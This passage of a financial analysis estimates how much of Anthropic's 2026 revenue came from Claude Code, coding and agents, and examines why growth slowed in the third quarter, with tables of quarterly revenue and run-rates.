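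The report doesn't divide the $24 billion between Claude Code and Codex. FutureSearch estimated a split using a survey by JetBrains, a maker of programming software, in which 39% of developers used Claude Code at work and 16% used Codex. Dividing the money in the same proportion gives Claude Code $17 billion. This assumes that employers spend the same amount on the average user of each product, which is doubtful because spending varies widely between users.

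Other surveys measure how many organisations use AI, not how much they spend on it. Anthropic's *The 2026 State of AI Agents Report* finds that more than nine in ten organisations use AI to help with coding. That figure includes AI from any company, and it gives an organisation where three engineers are trying out a tool the same weight as Uber. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the result, since it sells AI coding tools.

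GitHub Copilot led in coding in a16z's January survey of large companies, *Leaders, Gainers and Unexpected Winners in the Enterprise AI Arms Race*. That seems to contradict Menlo's estimate that established software companies get only 4% of coding spending, or about $1.4 billion a year. Both can be right if many companies pay a small fee for Copilot and fewer pay very large bills for Claude Code. Spending also changed a lot between January and September.

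The other study from the venture firm a16z, *Where Enterprises Are Actually Adopting AI*, puts coding ahead of every other business use by nearly a factor of ten. This supports the view that coding was the largest single use companies paid for. But the study covers the whole industry, so it can't show how much of Anthropic's revenue came from coding.

### Why a share of use is not a share of revenue

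Data on use is a poor substitute for revenue because prices vary too much. According to Menlo's report, models that anyone can download handled 19% of US companies' tokens in September but received only 4% of the spending, because they cost an average of 13 cents per million tokens, compared with 70 cents for closed models.

The same problem affects the traffic on OpenRouter, the service Summerville used to study the new tokenizer. Menlo, which has also invested in OpenRouter, reports that agents now use 80% of the tokens there, about seven times as many as people's own requests use. Agents mostly reread cached text, which is cheap to do. At the prices in the earlier example, seven agent tokens cost about the same as one chat token, so agents would account for about half of the spending. These figures cover hundreds of models, and the agents do many kinds of work besides coding.

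Anthropic's *Economic Index* counts conversations, so it can overstate or understate coding's share of the cost. In a hypothetical set of 100 conversations, 30 are about code. Ten of the 100 are 60-call agent tasks at $2.43 each, and the rest are chats at 1.35 cents each. Coding accounts for 96% of the cost if all ten agent tasks are coding jobs, but less than 2% if they are all office jobs.

Counts of finished code are an even less direct measure of revenue. Amplifying's *Cursor* credits Cursor's agent with 1.1 million changes, as of 9 June, to public code on GitHub, a site where programmers store code. Amplifying warns that such estimates can swing by 30% to 40% between measurements. They also exclude the private code that companies pay most to have written, and they count a one-line correction the same as a week's work.

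### The range for each quantity

The ranges below are estimates for the second quarter, and only the one for Claude Code has much direct evidence behind it.

| Source of revenue | Share of the quarter | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 17–33% | $2.0–3.8 billion |
| All coding | 25–50% | $2.9–5.8 billion |
| All agents | 25–80% | $2.9–9.2 billion |

The low end for Claude Code is the $8 billion run-rate, which is close to February's share. The high end comes from September, when Anthropic's total run-rate was probably about $73 billion, between July's $65 billion and Sacra's estimate of $80 billion for the end of October. Claude Code's $17 billion from companies would be 23% of that. Adding half of all subscription revenue, to allow for individual developers, contributes another $7.4 billion a year and brings the share to 33%. That is generous, since some of those subscriptions are company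 seats that Menlo has already counted.

If Claude Code brought in 18% of Anthropic's revenue throughout the first quarter, it earned about $0.85 billion in that quarter and supplied between 16% and 43% of the $6.8 billion increase in the second. It could easily have contributed more to the growth than any other product, but it supplied less than half of it.

The range for all coding includes an additional 6% to 11% for products such as Cursor. It also includes a few percentage points for programming tools that companies build on the Claude Platform and for code written in chat, though no one has measured either. Coding could have supplied as much as half of the quarter's revenue, but only if nearly all of these estimates are at their upper limits.

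The range for agents is wide because Anthropic doesn't publish their share of metered use. The low end assumes agents did little beyond coding. The high end is nearly all metered revenue, which would mean simple chatbots and one-step requests brought in very little.

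## Whether the second-quarter demand lasted

Revenue rose again in the third quarter of 2026, to $16.956 billion, according to the unaudited accounts that Rijo cites from the amended S-1. It could have fallen if the second quarter's record had come from customers who were only trying Claude out, or who had lost track of their bills, and then cut back. But quarterly growth slowed from 144% to 47%, and the increase in dollars shrank from $6.8 billion to $5.4 billion. Cape Fear Advisors (2026) pointed out in *Anthropic, First Read* that the third quarter was the first to add fewer dollars than the one before.

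| Quarter | Revenue | Increase on previous quarter | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q2 2025 | $0.787 billion | $0.4 billion | 109% |
| Q3 2025 | $1.382 billion | $0.6 billion | 76% |
| Q4 2025 | $2.040 billion | $0.7 billion | 48% |
| Q1 2026 | $4.731 billion | $2.7 billion | 132% |
| Q2 2026 | $11.555 billion | $6.8 billion | 144% |
| Q3 2026 | $16.956 billion | $5.4 billion | 47% |

The percentage growth rate was almost certain to fall, because another 144% increase would have meant revenue of $28.2 billion. The smaller dollar increase is better evidence that demand was growing more slowly.

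### A slow late summer and a strong October

Run-rates show the slowdown in more detail. Reuters' *Anthropic revenue run rate tops $65 billion, source says* (2026) attributes the July figure to a person familiar with the matter. Anthropic disclosed the October figure in the second amendment to its S-1, filed on 10 November. *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped* (Ehsan, 2026) reports that figure and calculates the September one.

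| Date | Run-rate revenue | Average monthly growth since the previous date |
|---|---|---|
| May 2026 | over $47 billion | |
| End of July | over $65 billion | about 15% |
| 30 September | about $71 billion | about 4.5% |
| 31 October | about $81 billion | 14% |

Sacra independently put the October figure at $80 billion.

The July and September run-rates correspond to revenue of about $5.5 billion and $5.8 billion in those months, which leaves $5.6 billion of the quarter's total for August. Sales were almost flat between July and August. If sales had stayed at July's level all quarter, revenue would still have reached $16.4 billion, so nearly nine-tenths of the third quarter's increase over the second came from growth that had happened by July.

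The run-rate rose by $10 billion in October, about as much as it rose each month in April and May if it reached $47 billion late in May. If sales stayed at October's level for the whole fourth quarter, revenue would be about $20.4 billion, 20% more than in the third quarter.

Anthropic warns in the filing that holidays can distort the run-rate and that its growth will slow, possibly sharply. Investors still bought a record $81.3 billion of shares when the company went public later in November, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026).

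### Why growth slowed

Anthropic quantified only one of the proposed explanations. It estimated that price cuts on new model versions and contractual discounts lowered revenue by about $600 million between the two quarters. Adding that amount back raises third-quarter growth from 47% to 52% and the dollar increase to $6.0 billion, which is still less than the second quarter's increase. This adjustment may overstate the effect of lower prices, since some customers probably used Claude more because it was cheaper.

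Opus 5.5 costs $4 per million tokens read and $20 per million written, down from $5 and $25 for its predecessor, Opus 5. The company didn't say why it cut prices, but Nolan suggests that competitors' cuts may have forced it to. The $600 million estimate doesn't appear to include customers who moved to a cheaper Claude model. At November's list prices, a customer who switched from Fable 5.1 to Sonnet 5.5 and used the same number of tokens would pay 80% less.

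The other explanations come mostly from commentators. Mowshowitz thinks Claude fared worse than its rivals for a while. Users disliked Opus 4.7, 4.8 and 5, OpenAI's Astra model was impressive, and some customers objected to Anthropic's data-retention terms for Fable, which the S-1 also discusses. The timing doesn't fit Opus 4.7 very well, because Anthropic released it in April and revenue then rose faster than ever. Opus 5 fits better. In the week to 18 August, it ranked ninth by tokens processed on OpenRouter, according to Sacra, while OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna ranked third after OpenAI had cut its prices. But a cheaper model can process more tokens and still bring in less revenue.

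Deutscher (2026), in *Anthropic’s quarterly revenue jumps to $17B, losses grow ahead of IPO*, mentions competition from OpenAI, Google and open-source models, and notes that Google's Gemini 4 Carbon beats Opus 5.5 on several benchmarks. Google released that model on 28 October, so it can't have affected the third quarter. Deutscher says Anthropic used expensive short-term computing that quarter because it needed more hardware than it had expected. If much of that computing was for serving customers, demand was still growing faster than Anthropic had planned for.

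Mowshowitz repeats a claim that use is usually weak in the third quarter. The flat August and strong October fit this, since many office workers take holidays in August. But a better or cheaper model released in the autumn could produce the same pattern, and in 2025 revenue rose by more dollars in the third quarter than in the second. Mowshowitz expected growth to pick up again in the fourth quarter, and October's figure is consistent with that so far.

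Much of the slowdown may have come from the five largest customers. If their share of second-quarter revenue matched their share for the half-year, their spending rose by only about 6% in the third quarter, from $3.4 billion to $3.6 billion, while other customers' spending rose by 63%. If the top five's spending had also risen by 63%, third-quarter revenue would have been about $18.9 billion and the dollar increase would have been larger than in the second quarter. This rough estimate suggests that demand was spreading among other customers while the largest customers' spending levelled off.

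### The sceptics' case

In June, just after Anthropic had confidentially filed to go public, Axios said corporate America was entering its "AI sticker shock phase". An early Anthropic investor said companies were starting to notice how much they spent on Claude. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called concern about costs "the most fair criticism of AI so far". In a survey of nearly 1,000 companies by the consultancy Bain, 40% said AI had cut their costs by less than 10%. The survey wasn't specifically about Claude, and cost savings don't capture the benefit to a company that used AI to build more software with the same staff.

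Forrester's *Anthropic’s Proposed IPO Will Change The Economics Of Enterprise AI* reported that some organisations had already reduced their use of Claude Code because of the cost, and advised buyers to avoid long contracts and consider several suppliers.

The most extreme example is the half-billion-dollar monthly bill, which Axios heard about second-hand from the client's AI consultant. A customer that large would probably have been among Anthropic's top five, at least for that quarter. If the whole bill fell in the second quarter, it accounted for 7% of the increase. If the client then spent nothing, other customers' spending must have risen by 53% in the third quarter. This one accident therefore makes little difference to the growth, so the sceptics' case depends on there having been many smaller ones.

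Cheaper models were the other worry. Matt Rogers, the chief executive of the household-appliance company Mill, told Axios that the risk of businesses switching to them was "existential and, frankly, escalating". In July, *Microsoft is reportedly ditching OpenAI's and Anthropic's AI models* (Wheatley, 2026) covered a report that Microsoft was turning to its own models to save money. In August, PYMNTS's *Anthropic Customers Switch to Cheaper Models Ahead of IPO* (2026) relayed a similar report about Anthropic's customers. When the S-1 came out, Marcus (2026) asked in *What Anthropic left out of their draft S-1* what had happened to demand since the decline of "tokenmaxxing" (slang for using as many tokens as possible), and complained that parts of the document left out the third quarter. Mowshowitz replied that Anthropic couldn't have prepared full accounts in 26 days, and the amendment supplied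 them a week later.

Cheap models can reduce Anthropic's revenue even if few customers leave. Patience (2026) argues in *Patience on AI* that models anyone can download "don't need to win market share to set the price". A buyer can improve its chance of a discount just by showing that a cheaper model could do the job.

PitchBook's *Anthropic Is Winning on Value, Not Price* (2026) replies that customers care about the cost of a finished task, not the price of a token:

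cost per completed task = cost of one attempt × expected number of attempts

PitchBook concludes that a model at a quarter of the price that needs three tries "is not cheaper", but three tries at that price cost 25% less than one try with the expensive model. The argument is stronger if it includes the time people spend checking results. Suppose the expensive model costs $4 per attempt and succeeds the first time, the cheap one costs $1 and needs three tries, and checking each result takes $1 of an employee's time. The expensive model then costs $5 per finished task and the cheap one $6. When checking is automatic, as with many programming tests, the cheap model costs less.

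### What existing customers did next

Anthropic's defenders can point to its 900% net revenue retention at the end of September, well after the first complaints about bills. The number of customers paying at least $100,000 also rose more than twelvefold over the same year, which overspending by a few careless companies couldn't have caused.

Both measures look back over a year, however, so they can hide a recent fall in spending. Suppose a company spent $1 million in the third quarter of 2025, $12 million in the second quarter of 2026 and $9 million in the following quarter. Its annual retention would be 900%, although it had just cut its spending by a quarter. The customer count uses payments over twelve months, so a company that spent $150,000 on a trial in April and then stopped would still have counted as a large customer in September.

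Growth in total revenue is better evidence that customers as a whole didn't cut back. PitchBook's Harrison Rolfes also expected usage to grow faster than prices fell, and gave Morningstar the example of Vercel, which hosts websites and offers Claude to developers. In Vercel's July data, token use rose by 59% while the average price fell by 13.6%, so spending rose by 37%. Rolfes called this the Jevons paradox, in which people spend more on something when it gets cheaper because they use so much more of it. The figures fit that explanation, but they come from a single platform, and use might have risen almost as much without any fall in price.

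### Revenue that recurs without a contract

Rolfes said Anthropic's revenue "looks repeatable but not necessarily contractual". A software team that has Claude Code review every change to its code will probably pay for those reviews again next month, because it will have more changes to review. But no contract obliges it to, so it could switch models tomorrow or have Claude review only the riskiest changes.

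The S-1 reports remaining performance obligations, which are revenue that customers have contracted for but Anthropic has not yet recognised. Sacra puts them at $10.8 billion on 30 June and $13.8 billion on 30 September. The June figure equalled 85 days of sales at the second quarter's pace, but by September the contracts covered only 75 days because sales had grown faster than commitments.

EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Lists Remaining Performance Obligations and Commitments* (2026) explains that use also affects when Anthropic recognises this revenue. Suppose a customer commits to spending $12 million over a year and uses $5 million of tokens in the first three months. Anthropic recognises the $5 million, and $7 million remains outstanding. If the customer uses up the rest by the sixth month and keeps buying tokens, Anthropic earns more than the contract promised, but the extra was never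 in the outstanding total. Contracted revenue is therefore a poor forecast of a fast-growing business's total revenue. US accounting rules also let companies leave out contracts of a year or less, so the outstanding total may omit some commitments.

The contracted revenue is more useful as a guide to what Anthropic could count on if customers cut back. According to Sacra, $69.8 billion of Anthropic's purchase commitments and leases, nearly all for computing, falls due in the year after 30 September. That is five times the contracted revenue. Kahn also contrasts Anthropic's fixed computing costs with customers who can leave at any time.

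Customers who signed commitments can reconsider when they run out of tokens. The Information's *How Anthropic and OpenAI Are Fighting for Enterprise Spending* describes Anthropic firmly resisting discounts at that point, which gave OpenAI, which was more flexible, a chance to win them over. Anthropic evidently thought most of these customers would pay without discounts.

Spellbook, which makes contract-review software for lawyers, moved much of its spending on models from Anthropic to OpenAI after Anthropic entered its market with Claude for Legal, according to a Forbes report from November that Sacra cites. The reported reason was competition from its own supplier, not a large bill. A software company like Spellbook can switch fairly easily because its users may not know which model the product uses. Other companies that build on Claude face the same conflict whenever Anthropic launches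 a product like theirs.

### Inferring the second quarter's causes from the third

The third-quarter result makes it very unlikely that most of the second quarter's revenue was temporary. If half of it had disappeared in July, the other half would have had to nearly triple in three months to reach $16.956 billion, faster growth than in any quarter in the table. If a fifth had disappeared, the rest would have had to grow by 83%, which is quite possible for a company that had just grown by 144%. The second-quarter total could therefore include a fair amount of wasteful or experimental spending.

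A wave of adoption or a price rise can produce one exceptional quarter followed by a slower one, so slower growth doesn't show that the earlier spending was wasteful. A company that gave Claude Code to all its engineers on 1 April and has paid $500,000 a month since would have added $1.5 million to the second quarter's increase and nothing to the third's, although its demand lasted. The new tokenizer in Opus 4.7 would have had a similar effect, because it raised costs only once.

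Third-quarter results also give little help in choosing between coding and agents as explanations for the growth. Either kind of demand could have lasted through the summer, and cheaper rivals could have taken business from both. Anthropic could learn more by checking how much the customers whose spending rose most between March and June spent on each product in the months that followed.
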